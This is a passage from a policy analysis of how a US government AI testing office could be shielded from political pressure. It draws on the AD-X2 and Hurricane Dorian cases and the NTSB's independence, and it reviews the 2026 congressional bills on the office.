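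Even so, the department apparently never lifted its ban on distributing the additive publications, according to NIST's history. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated April 16, is marked "administratively restricted" on its cover and has a 2015 stamp approving its public release. The committee that reviewed the Bureau's operations recommended that the Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, to keep the Bureau out of politics. The Bureau eventually gave up such testing.

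Ritchie stayed in business, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its first complaint against him in 1956. Later results supported the Bureau on the chemistry. In July 1953 its staff had put three treated and three untreated cells back into ordinary service, and after ten and a half years the treated cells had 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones.

The AI evaluator mainly tests commercial products and, unlike the Bureau, usually names them. A department that wanted to avoid another Astin affair could keep the evaluator's director in place and end the tests that cause trouble.

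### The hurricane and the unsigned statement

On Sunday, September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". About twenty minutes later, the Birmingham, Alabama, office of the National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA, tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts" (Gustafson, 2019, *Request for Information Pursuant to the Inspector General Act of 1978*). Peggy Gustafson was the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal independence from the Secretary. She later found that the forecasters had been answering questions from the public, and found no evidence that they knew about the President's tweet.

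Her full account is in the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020). On the evening of September 5, Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the Weather Service appeared to have "intentionally contradicted the president". Mulvaney added that the president wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both".

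Ross was in Greece and gave the job to his chief of staff, Michael Walsh, who began texting NOAA's leaders at about 1 a.m. Washington time. In the morning Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Roberts, its communications director, met Commerce officials at the department. The group set out to write a timeline but wrote a public statement instead. David Dewhirst, a department lawyer, typed it on his iPad and saved no earlier drafts. The participants gave Gustafson conflicting accounts of who had wanted a statement and who had chosen the words.

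NOAA released the unsigned statement that afternoon. It said that the storm's winds "could impact Alabama" and that the Birmingham tweet "spoke in absolute terms" that did not match the best forecasts. This was accurate in a narrow sense, since the September 1 maps gave a small part of Alabama a 5 to 10 percent chance of winds above 39 miles per hour. But one Birmingham forecaster told investigators that the office usually waits for a probability of 30 to 40 percent before issuing even a watch, the milder of its two alerts. The tweet was a sensible summary for worried residents, and Dorian never threatened the state.

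Jacobs and Roberts said they had objected to the sentence about Birmingham but were overruled. The Commerce officials remembered no objection. Gustafson found no credible evidence that anybody had directly threatened to fire Jacobs, but she thought it reasonable for him to infer that his job depended on doing what the White House wanted. Jacobs told her he could have resigned or refused, but he expected the department to put out something worse without him, so he stayed and tried to tone the statement down.

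A scientist leading the AI evaluator might reason the same way about a test report. Jacobs probably made the statement milder, but his presence also let Commerce officials describe it as NOAA's own.

### What the investigators found

Gustafson concluded that the department had led a "flawed process" that discounted NOAA, and had required a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests. She also found that Commerce officials had failed to understand that the tweet was a public safety message. She blamed Walsh and Dewhirst in particular, faulted Jacobs for not involving more of his own staff, and reported that Roberts had deleted relevant text messages. She warned that the rebuke could have a "chilling effect" on forecasters' future warnings.

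Gustafson sent Ross the final report on June 26, 2020, and planned to post it three days later, after the department had marked any passages it considered legally privileged. On July 1 she complained in *The Department Is Actively Preventing OIG from Completing an Evaluation* (Gustafson, 2020) that Ross's staff were making general claims of privilege and refusing to identify specific passages. She said this amounted to a "pocket veto" and gave them until July 9.

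The department denied obstructing the inspector general, according to Government Executive's *IG* (2020). KSL's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump-hurricane flap* reported that Jerry Moran, a Republican senator, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, told Ross they expected his employees to cooperate. CNN (2020) covered the report's release on July 9. The timing suggests that the public complaint and the senators' letter prompted the release, though the department never said so.

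The other investigation came under NOAA's scientific integrity policy, which bars political interference with research and with how scientists communicate it. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Craig McLean, a senior NOAA official, had defended the forecasters in a memo and promised to look into the statement. McLean and Jane Lubchenco, a former head of NOAA, were among those who filed four formal complaints, AIP reported. Because the complaints concerned the head of the agency, NOAA's integrity officer hired an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate.

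Its panel found that Jacobs and Roberts had violated the policy twice, by failing to consult the Birmingham office and by issuing a statement driven by external political pressure. It cleared NOAA's leaders of improperly restricting what forecasters could tell the media. In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) accepted all three findings on NOAA's behalf.

The policy applied only to NOAA personnel, so the panel could not judge the officials at Commerce and the White House who had asked for the statement. It also had no access to several who were heavily involved. As a result, it found only two people responsible, both of whom said they had argued against the worst sentence. Volz acknowledged that the two had been under "significant external pressure".

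### Consequences for the people involved

The panel recommended no punishments, VOA reported, and McLean regretted that Jacobs would face none. Jacobs denied breaking the policy. Trump had nominated him in January 2020 to lead NOAA permanently. The Senate did not vote on that nomination but confirmed Jacobs in 2025 after Trump nominated him again. Roberts had moved to another Commerce agency in December 2019.

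The forecasters kept their jobs, and their superiors quickly supported them. The day after the statement, the Weather Service's leaders sent all their staff a message of praise without asking NOAA or the department for approval. Two days later, the agency's director commended the Birmingham office at a conference in Alabama, where the audience gave its forecasters a standing ovation.

Volz's decision included ten recommendations. One was a formal agreement that NOAA would control the scientific content of severe weather announcements, while Commerce could comment on policy. Others were a procedure for having the inspector general or another agency investigate senior political officials, and an integrity policy for the whole department.

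Commerce already had a department-level policy of a kind, a 2011 memorandum that NOAA's *SIC Department of Commerce and Other Policies* describes as under revision. The Department of Commerce (2026) has since issued a full order on scientific integrity. A later presidential order on science prompted it, so the department's order can't be treated simply as a late response to Volz.

### Which checks cover the AI evaluator

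The pressure behind the 1953 clash began with a businessman and went through Congress and a new Secretary, taking almost five years to threaten the director's job. In 2019 the pressure began in the White House and led to a public statement in less than a day, mostly through phone calls and texts. The evaluator is more exposed to pressure like that of 2019, because some of its officials now report informally to the White House.

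| Check | AD-X2, 1953 | Dorian, 2019 to 2020 | The AI evaluator, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Visiting Committee and National Academy of Sciences | National Academy of Public Administration | Possible, but nobody has to request a review of its findings |
| Inspector general | Did not exist | Investigated NOAA and the department | Covers the evaluator, NIST and the department |
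| Written integrity policy | Did not exist | Covered NOAA staff only | NIST and department-wide policies |
| Publicity | Helped restore Astin | Helped the forecasters and the inspector general | Weak when results are unpublished |

The inspector general is the strongest of these checks for the evaluator. By law, the office may investigate any of the department's "programs and operations", including a small center inside NIST and the Secretary's own staff. It can collect texts and emails, as Gustafson did, and the Secretary cannot legally stop its work.

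But an inspector general can only report and recommend. Gustafson took ten months to publish her report, which would be long enough for AI companies to replace the models in question. She also said it was outside her jurisdiction to examine how White House staff briefed the President. If a White House adviser persuaded the evaluator to drop a test, her successor could question the evaluator's staff but would have less power to investigate the adviser. The President can also remove an inspector general.

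The evaluator's staff also have a written policy, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program*. Its authorities include federal whistleblower law and a 2021 memorandum by President Biden on scientific integrity. The basis for such policies changed in May 2025, when Trump signed an order on "gold standard science" that restored the integrity policies of his first term, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*. NIST and the department then had to revise their rules. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) lists NIST among the bureaus with scientific missions, and SPARC's *GSS Policy Brief* (2025) reported that NIST was adding the order's nine principles to its program.

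The change may be smaller than the order's wording suggests. AIP found that most agencies' plans continued or expanded existing practices. The order does close part of the gap that Volz identified, at least formally, because it covers the whole department rather than a single bureau, but it does not apply to the White House.

NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2022), a later version of the policy that Jacobs violated, defines interference as suppressing or altering findings or impeding their timely release. The definition excludes anything that a statute, executive order, presidential memorandum or other legal authority explicitly requires. It does not bind NIST, but under a similar rule, the reported halt to the evaluator's publications in June 2026 would probably have counted as interference, because the executive order that officials were carrying out did not require a halt. A president could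 bring such a halt within the exception by signing a memorandum that explicitly required it.

Enforcement would also be awkward. NOAA's integrity officer went outside the agency because the complaints were about its acting head. The evaluator's acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST, so a complaint about him would call for going outside NIST.

NIST still has a visiting committee, but NIST's director appoints its members, and it advises on the agency as a whole. Anyone reviewing a disputed AI test would also need to see material that companies consider confidential, and perhaps classified results. Other laboratories cannot easily repeat the evaluator's tests on an American model before its release.

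In 1953 hundreds of the scientists also threatened to leave, including people the military needed. The evaluator's specialists could find better-paid jobs just as easily, but there are only a few dozen of them, and an official who found their results inconvenient might not mind if they left.

Publicity strongly influenced the outcome of both cases, and it was possible because the scientists' findings were already public. The Bureau had published its circular two years before Weeks took office, and the Birmingham tweet had been online for five days before NOAA disowned it, so everyone could see what the scientists had found and what officials had done about it. The evaluator's findings are now often unpublished. If officials withhold an evaluation of an AI model, an inspector general may never learn that there is anything to investigate unless someone inside complains.

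## How the aviation accident investigator left its parent department

In 1974 Congress voted to take the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a small investigative office, out of the Department of Transportation because it no longer trusted that the board could judge the department freely. The NTSB finds the causes of accidents in aviation and other kinds of transport and recommends changes, but it has no power to regulate. It began in 1967 as part of the new department, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. The board therefore often had to decide whether another part of its own department had helped cause a crash.

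### Inside the department, 1967 to 1975

Congress knew about this conflict from the start. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that separated the board, explains that Congress had meant the board to be independent and placed it in the department only for "housekeeping purposes". The board would have fewer than 300 employees, and a large department could handle its personnel and budget services more cheaply.

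In October 1970, in the first known attempt to change a finding, the head of the FAA and his deputy asked the board to let their agency revise accident reports before publication. They objected to an unreleased report that gave the FAA some responsibility for a 1969 midair collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. The next March its chairman, John Reed, promised senators that he would promptly report any interference, but he did not mention the FAA's request. He said in 1973 that he hadn't considered the request serious.

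The White House also wanted to choose the board's staff. According to the committee, the President's aides pressed Reed to remove the executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat whose work Reed praised. In January 1971 they sent a former aide to a Republican senator, who began signing letters as executive director while the incumbent still held the job. Reed and an assistant secretary of transportation then drove the executive director out through "subterfuges designed to circumvent civil service regulations". The newcomer became general manager, with almost the same duties. He had no background in aviation safety, and he told the accident investigators that the White House had sent him to "straighten the Board out". He also tried and failed to change the definition of "probable cause", the main conclusion of an accident report.

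The third dispute was about the board's own status. In its annual report for 1971, the board asked for a reorganization that would end doubts about its independence. In March 1973, members were considering whether to repeat the request when a department official telephoned Reed. The members' letters to the committee give different accounts of the message. William Haley wrote that Reed had warned him that "those Republican Members will be disciplined" if they supported the request, and that the board should avoid criticizing the FAA in public. Isabel Burgess remembered hearing only that the Secretary was "furious" and that she should make her own decision. Reed confirmed that the official had mentioned discipline, but said the man had called back to withdraw the threat.

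The committee called this "the most egregious example" of interference. It had a Democratic majority and was criticizing a Republican administration, seven weeks after President Richard Nixon resigned. In their letters, four of the five members, including Reed, denied knowing of any pressure from the department on the substance of their reports. Their denial is hard to reconcile with the FAA's request in 1970, but nobody described a finding that had changed.

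Congress therefore acted on evidence similar to that about the AI evaluator in 2026, when officials replaced its leaders and restricted its publications but are not known to have altered a result. The committee considered this kind of evidence sufficient because the appearance of independence was "as important as the reality". If people believed the board was an arm of the department, they would not trust its account of a crash even when it was right.

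### The 1974 Act and the current law

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 became law on January 3, 1975, and the board left the department that April. In *Public Law 93-633* (1975), the U.S. Congress explained that the board had to reach conclusions that might be critical of other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from every other. The board had been formally independent since 1966, so Congress was deciding that formal independence inside a department was not enough.

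The law limits the President's power to choose and remove the board's members. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization* section on the board, the President appoints five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must have relevant technical expertise. The President may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", standard wording meant to prevent dismissal over a disagreement. The term and the removal rule were designed to work together. A fixed term alone might discourage a president from removing someone but doesn't prevent it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions*.

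The board also controls its own staff, and the Secretary of Transportation has no say. The chairman appoints and supervises most employees, sets their pay and oversees spending, subject to the board's general policies. Each of the other members chooses their own office staff. These rules would not necessarily have saved the executive director in 1971, because the chairman gave in to the White House.

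Other agencies may take part in an investigation, but the U.S. Code's *General authority* section bars them from taking part in the board's decision about probable cause. In 1970 the FAA tried to take over the wording of that conclusion, which it could not lawfully do under this section.

The board also has reporting duties that the AI evaluator does not. It must report on every accident it investigates and put the report online free of charge. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days.

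Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each safety recommendation from the board in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The Secretary can refuse a recommendation, as elected governments should be able to, but the board publishes both the recommendation and the answer.

Finally, the board can send its budget request straight to Congress. The U.S. Code requires it to give Congress a copy at the same time as it submits the request to the President or the White House budget office. No official may require the board to clear the request with another agency first. Both rules also cover its prepared testimony and legislative proposals. NIST can't send its budget request for the AI evaluator straight to Congress.

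The board's leaders do not always use this freedom. In its submission to Congress for fiscal 2026, the NTSB adopted the President's figure of $145 million for 445 staff, $3 million below the level Congress had authorized. The letter accompanying the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says that the board prepared the request "in compliance with" guidance from the White House budget office. A chairman who hopes to keep the President's support may decide not to ask for more, even though the law allows it.

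### Criticism of the FAA and what came of it

The board has often criticized the FAA since leaving the department. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the board reported that helicopters using a route along the Potomac River could pass as little as 75 feet below airliners approaching one of the runways. The FAA's own data showed more than 15,000 occasions since 2021 when helicopters and commercial planes came close to each other near the airport. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly criticized the FAA for failing to act on this information.

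The board issued an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters off that part of the route whenever planes were using the runway. Within days, the FAA went further and permanently closed that stretch.

This was an unusually easy case, because 67 people had just died near the capital and the new Transportation Secretary could blame his predecessors. Other recommendations have taken much longer. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the board urged the FAA to make airlines reduce the flammable vapor in their planes' tanks. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until 2008.

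It is harder to show that separation made the board more outspoken, since it had already stood up to the FAA in 1970, when both were part of the same department. The Act clearly made such resistance easier, because members no longer share a department with the people they criticize or depend on them for money and staff.

### Appropriations and dismissals

The board still depends on Congress for money every year. At a House hearing in 2022, Homendy said the board's aviation safety office had shrunk from 137 people in 2013 to 108 when she took over in 2021, which helped explain why reports were taking longer. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Asks for Funding & Personnel Increases* reports her estimate that the board needed about 600 staff and $250 million a year to work at full efficiency, compared with the 400 or so people and $110 million to $120 million it had. Its legal independence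 let Homendy ask openly for twice as much money, but the 2026 budget was far below her figure.

The protection against removal did not stop President Trump from dismissing Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman, on May 5, 2025. Brown's term ran until the end of 2026. He got no explanation and immediately lost access to his office and staff, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents him. Brown sued, and Fortune (2025) reported that the administration asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. The administration did not argue that Brown had neglected his duties. He later added a claim of racial discrimination.

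Trump removed a second member, Todd Inman, on March 6, 2026. Inman had been chief of staff at the Department of Transportation in Trump's first term. AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed* (2026) quotes a statement in which Inman said he had received no reason. The White House later cited reports of misconduct and misuse of resources, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB board member fired over reports of misconduct and misuse of resources*. Misconduct in office could be a lawful cause for removal even under the 1974 Act, but a president who can remove members at will does not have to prove it.

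No public evidence connects either dismissal to an accident report, but the dismissals have left the board vulnerable to further departures. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that Michael Graham, who had replaced Brown as vice chairman, announced in August that he would retire on October 2. That would leave three members unless someone filled a seat first. The board needs at least three to carry out its duties, so losing one more would prevent it from adopting reports.

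### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court removed much of the legal basis for such protections on June 29, 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, although the statute let him remove commissioners only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when creating many independent agencies.

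The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Because the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single President, the majority concluded that any officer who uses part of that power must answer to the President, and that the President must therefore be able to remove the officer at will. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court.

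Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that no clause of the Constitution deals with removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be different. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

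The majority did not fully define executive power. It said an agency exercises this power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

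The NTSB was a less clear-cut case than the FTC. It can't regulate and its recommendations aren't binding, but it can compel companies to give it evidence, and it hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended or revoked. On October 31, 2026, a federal district court dismissed Brown's two lawsuits. The case summary *Brown v. Trump* (Krumins, Price and Abufarha, 2025, since updated) reports that the court held that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress therefore cannot shield them from removal. The court also rejected his discrimination claim but may have left him able to bring it again. The removal rule is still in the U.S. Code, but it gives the members no practical protection unless a higher court disagrees.

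*Slaughter* left the board's other safeguards in place. The board is still outside the department, hires its own staff, publishes its reports and sends its budget request directly to Congress. The President needs the Senate's consent to replace a member and cannot fill more than three seats from one party. A president who dislikes an upcoming report could dismiss members, but could not simply order the Secretary of Transportation to rewrite it.

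Congress can also still write rules about how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that would need a vote from the minority party. Such rules would make it harder for a president to steer an agency's decisions, but they could also leave the agency unable to decide anything. The NTSB is shrinking, for example, and a president could stop its work by removing members and leaving their seats empty.

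After the decision, Congress may have to choose between giving the AI evaluator stronger powers over companies and protecting its head from removal by the President. An office that tests models by agreement and publishes the results does not enforce anything against a private company, so Congress might still be able to protect its head. If Congress also let the office demand models and documents, its head would look more like a member of the NTSB, and the protection would probably fail in court.

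The Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head, from being fired. If the evaluator stayed inside Commerce, its director might count as an inferior officer, but would still take orders from the Secretary.

### How an AI evaluator differs

Moving the evaluator out of NIST, as some have proposed, would address a slightly different conflict of interest. The board judges agencies of its former parent department, especially the FAA, while the evaluator judges private companies' products. Commerce has its own interests in the results, but a model's test results don't normally reflect on the department itself. The evaluator is also much smaller. Congress thought a board of fewer than 300 people needed a department's administrative help, and an office of a few dozen would find it even harder to support its own lawyers,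 accountants and personnel staff.

The board investigates after an accident. A plane crash is public, so everyone knows there should be a report, and the law can require one for each investigation. The evaluator often tests models before release, and outsiders may not know that a test took place. A similar duty to report would need a different trigger, such as the release of any model the evaluator had tested, and a much shorter deadline.

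The greatest difference is in legal powers. The board can subpoena witnesses and records, enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies, and ask a court to punish anyone who refuses. It can also release trade secrets to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to comment. The 1974 Act made these powers easier for companies to accept by barring the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

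The evaluator has to ask companies for access to their models, so if Congress required it to publish every result but gave it no power to obtain a model, a company that expected a bad report could refuse the test. The board, by contrast, can publish findings that embarrass an airline or a manufacturer and still count on getting the evidence after the next crash.

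## The 2026 bills and the protections they would give

Members of Congress wrote several competing plans for the AI evaluator in 2026. Some, such as the Senate's S. 3952, would put the office into law as a voluntary testing center. Others would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop a company from releasing a model. Only the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is known to have cleared a committee by early December. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, also introduced the House's 2024 bill.

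### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 in late June, Roll Call reported. The committee had prepared a replacement text for that meeting, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22. It keeps most of the bill drafted six days earlier but changes some important clauses on testing and publication.

The substitute would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. After that, no Secretary could lawfully close the center until the statute expired. But the substitute would not transfer the existing evaluator's staff, testing agreements or unfinished work to the new center, so Commerce would decide how much carried over. The substitute also contains two errors that Congress could easily correct. It gives tasks to an "Under Secretary of Commerce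 for Standards and Innovation", a post that does not exist, and the line it would add to the law's table of contents uses the name CAISI had in 2025.

The Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the center's director within three months of enactment. The substitute would require the director to have suitable experience but does not define it. It also sets no term, no removal protection and no rule about former employers. Under a long-standing legal principle, an official who appoints someone can also remove that person unless a statute provides otherwise, so the Secretary could dismiss the director at any time. The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment, so a later vacancy could last indefinitely.

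Testing would remain voluntary. The director would set up a process through which companies outside hostile countries could agree to classified or unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would also have to evaluate systems from developers in the United States and in countries such as China. That duty would make it harder for Commerce to stop testing American models altogether, although the substitute does not specify how many models the center must test or how thoroughly.

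The June 16 draft from the House Science Committee would have had NIST and the center's director define the advanced systems covered by the law. The substitute would have them do so "in coordination with" the White House science adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The director could still evaluate any other "relevant" system, even if these officials insisted on a narrow definition.

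The bill would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security decisions, and to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director would not need the Secretary of Commerce's approval to send them. This is the bill's clearest gain for the evaluator's independent judgment, but it would help only if the director were willing to displease the Secretary.

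### Publication and company secrets

The director "may" publish an evaluation if the director considers it appropriate. The June 16 draft would have required the center to publish any standards, guidelines and best practices it helped develop. The substitute dropped that duty, so the law would require the center to publish only the definition of covered systems.

The substitute also added an "Integrity" clause, which requires the center's publications to go through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, as far as the director finds this "practicable and appropriate". Scientific review can catch mistakes and give a director good grounds for resisting political edits. But NIST's leaders oversee the review, and the clause sets no deadline, so they could also use it to delay a report. Obernolte's 2024 bill would have given staff a confidential way to report interference with their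 research, but the 2026 text lacks this protection.

Congress would learn more than the public. Each year the Secretary, rather than the center's director, would send two congressional committees a report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages. The report would also assess new AI capabilities that could affect national security, including any that models already had, but it would not have to include the results for a particular model.

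Anything a company gave the director would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not make it public without the company's consent. The clause clearly covers a company's documents, but it is less clear whether it covers scores that the center obtains by testing a model the company has lent it. If it does, the American companies whose models CAISI used for comparison in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 could each have blocked publication of their own scores. The clause would not affect reports on models that anyone can download.

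The same clause bars any government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to share bad news with the center. It could also keep the center's best evidence from reaching the officials who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The bill separately denies the director any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.

### Fifteen experts and $20 million

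The bill would let the Secretary appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals to the center outside the usual rules on hiring and pay, with salaries up to the Vice President's. These would be in addition to the 15 such places NIST already has for the whole agency, under an authority that expires in August 2027. The limit is carelessly worded, because it applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the Secretary's power to appoint ordinary staff. Roll Call describes it as a limit on technical experts only, which is almost certainly what the sponsors meant.

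The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. That is twice the evaluator's current maximum but $7 million less than the Trump administration requested for 2027. Appropriators could provide less than the authorized amount. The center's statute would expire five years after enactment. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the statute would expire in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032, the last year of authorized funding.

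Obernolte considered $20 million "insufficient". At the committee's meeting he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the cap on experts, but withdrew both. He acknowledged that nobody knew the right figures yet, but expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money, but said the authorization should not "undermine future progress on the bill".

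Babin's caution probably concerned the House majority's rules for bringing bills to the floor. Republican leaders have generally required a bill that authorizes new spending to cut another authorization by the same amount, and to give any new program an end date. An additional $80 million a year would have required an equal cut elsewhere or a waiver from the leadership. These are party guidelines, so a different majority can drop them. They also can't fully explain the $20 million figure, because the substitute contains no cut to offset even that amount.

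### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte had already proposed $100 million a year in a larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release on June 4. The draft would have combined a stronger evaluator with rules for AI developers and a three-year block on many state AI laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page text within hours.

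Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would work with NIST's laboratories but could be a separate part of the Commerce Department rather than part of NIST. The Secretary would appoint the director and the rest of the staff, and the director would again have no fixed term or protection from removal.

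The draft gives the center 27 duties, many of which also appear in S. 3952. One new duty is to license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would audit AI developers. The center would set conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors, review their findings and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for the center's director.

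The draft's most original feature is its funding. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 and let the director collect fees from the auditors and from large developers. It defines large developers as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without waiting for an appropriation.

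Funding the center through fees on the companies it tests would have protected it against budget cuts better than any other proposal whose text is public. The center could become too friendly with those companies, but the draft limits that risk. The director would set the fees by public rule at no more than the center's costs, so a company could not reduce its payment to punish the center for a critical report. The Secretary could still replace the director, who would control the account.

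The draft would have required the center to publish periodic summaries of the auditors' combined findings, with redactions for trade secrets, national security and public safety. It would not have required the center to publish similar summaries of its own tests. Developers would have had to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they released a new frontier model, and the draft would have prohibited them from knowingly misleading the public about those results. Outsiders would still have had some information if Commerce silenced the evaluator, though it would have come from the companies.

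The center's statute would have expired after three years. Like H.R. 9363, the draft would have given the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy. It would also have required the director to consult the science adviser, three other departments and the intelligence agencies when designing and running evaluations. They would have had no veto, but they could have learned of an awkward test before it began.

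The draft also went against what the White House had asked for. IAPP's *A view from DC*, published by an association of privacy professionals, notes that less than three months earlier the administration had told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Enlarging an existing office avoided creating a new body, and by June the President was already moving towards closer oversight.

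### Proposals to move the evaluator

Taking the evaluator out of NIST would give it a separate budget, so its work would no longer compete with NIST's programs in quantum science or manufacturing. It would also remove the strongest administrative reason for the head of NIST to serve as the evaluator's acting director. But the evaluator would lose NIST's laboratories, its review procedures and an official who might object to an order from the Secretary of Commerce. If the office stayed in the Commerce Department, the Secretary would oversee it more directly.

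H.R. 9363 leaves the question of where to house the center to a study that the Secretary of Commerce "may" conduct but is not required to. The study would compare keeping the center in NIST, moving it to another Commerce agency, and making it a separate agency within the department. It would also recommend funding and any changes to the center's powers. The Secretary would have to send the study to Congress within 30 days of finishing it. The study would not have to consider moving the center out of Commerce, which would weaken the conflict between testing American AI and promoting it.

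Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before selling models above a set level of computing power. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has scientists, computers and buildings suited to secret work. The program would be new, however, and Commerce could keep its own evaluator.

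A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September would go much further. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The Secretary of Commerce and the head of NIST could not interfere with such a department, but the President could by replacing its secretary.

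### Three bills for a regulator in Commerce

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework for the most advanced models. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

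The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have given most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates the post in one line of its definitions, which adds only that the Secretary appoints the holder. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing private auditors. The official could also have exempted some models by raising the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a frontier model, but could not have lowered the threshold.

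*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized this arrangement and predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office". According to the post, the bill authorized no money, gave the new office no hiring powers and allowed it only narrow fees, although the June draft had provided all three generously. The President appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce with the Senate's consent. The bill also did not refer to CAISI, which had just lost its director, Chris Fall, and its best-known researcher, Paul Christiano.

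The criticism is fair. Commerce could have built the new office around CAISI's remaining staff, but it could equally have hired them away and left CAISI with little to do. The Under Secretary would have become the government's main official on AI risk without inheriting CAISI's methods or its agreements with companies.

By early December, Trahan had released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though she said they were still talking. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

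The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on private verification organizations to do the testing. The Secretary could not dismiss the people who ran the tests, so the job security of government scientists would matter less to the result.

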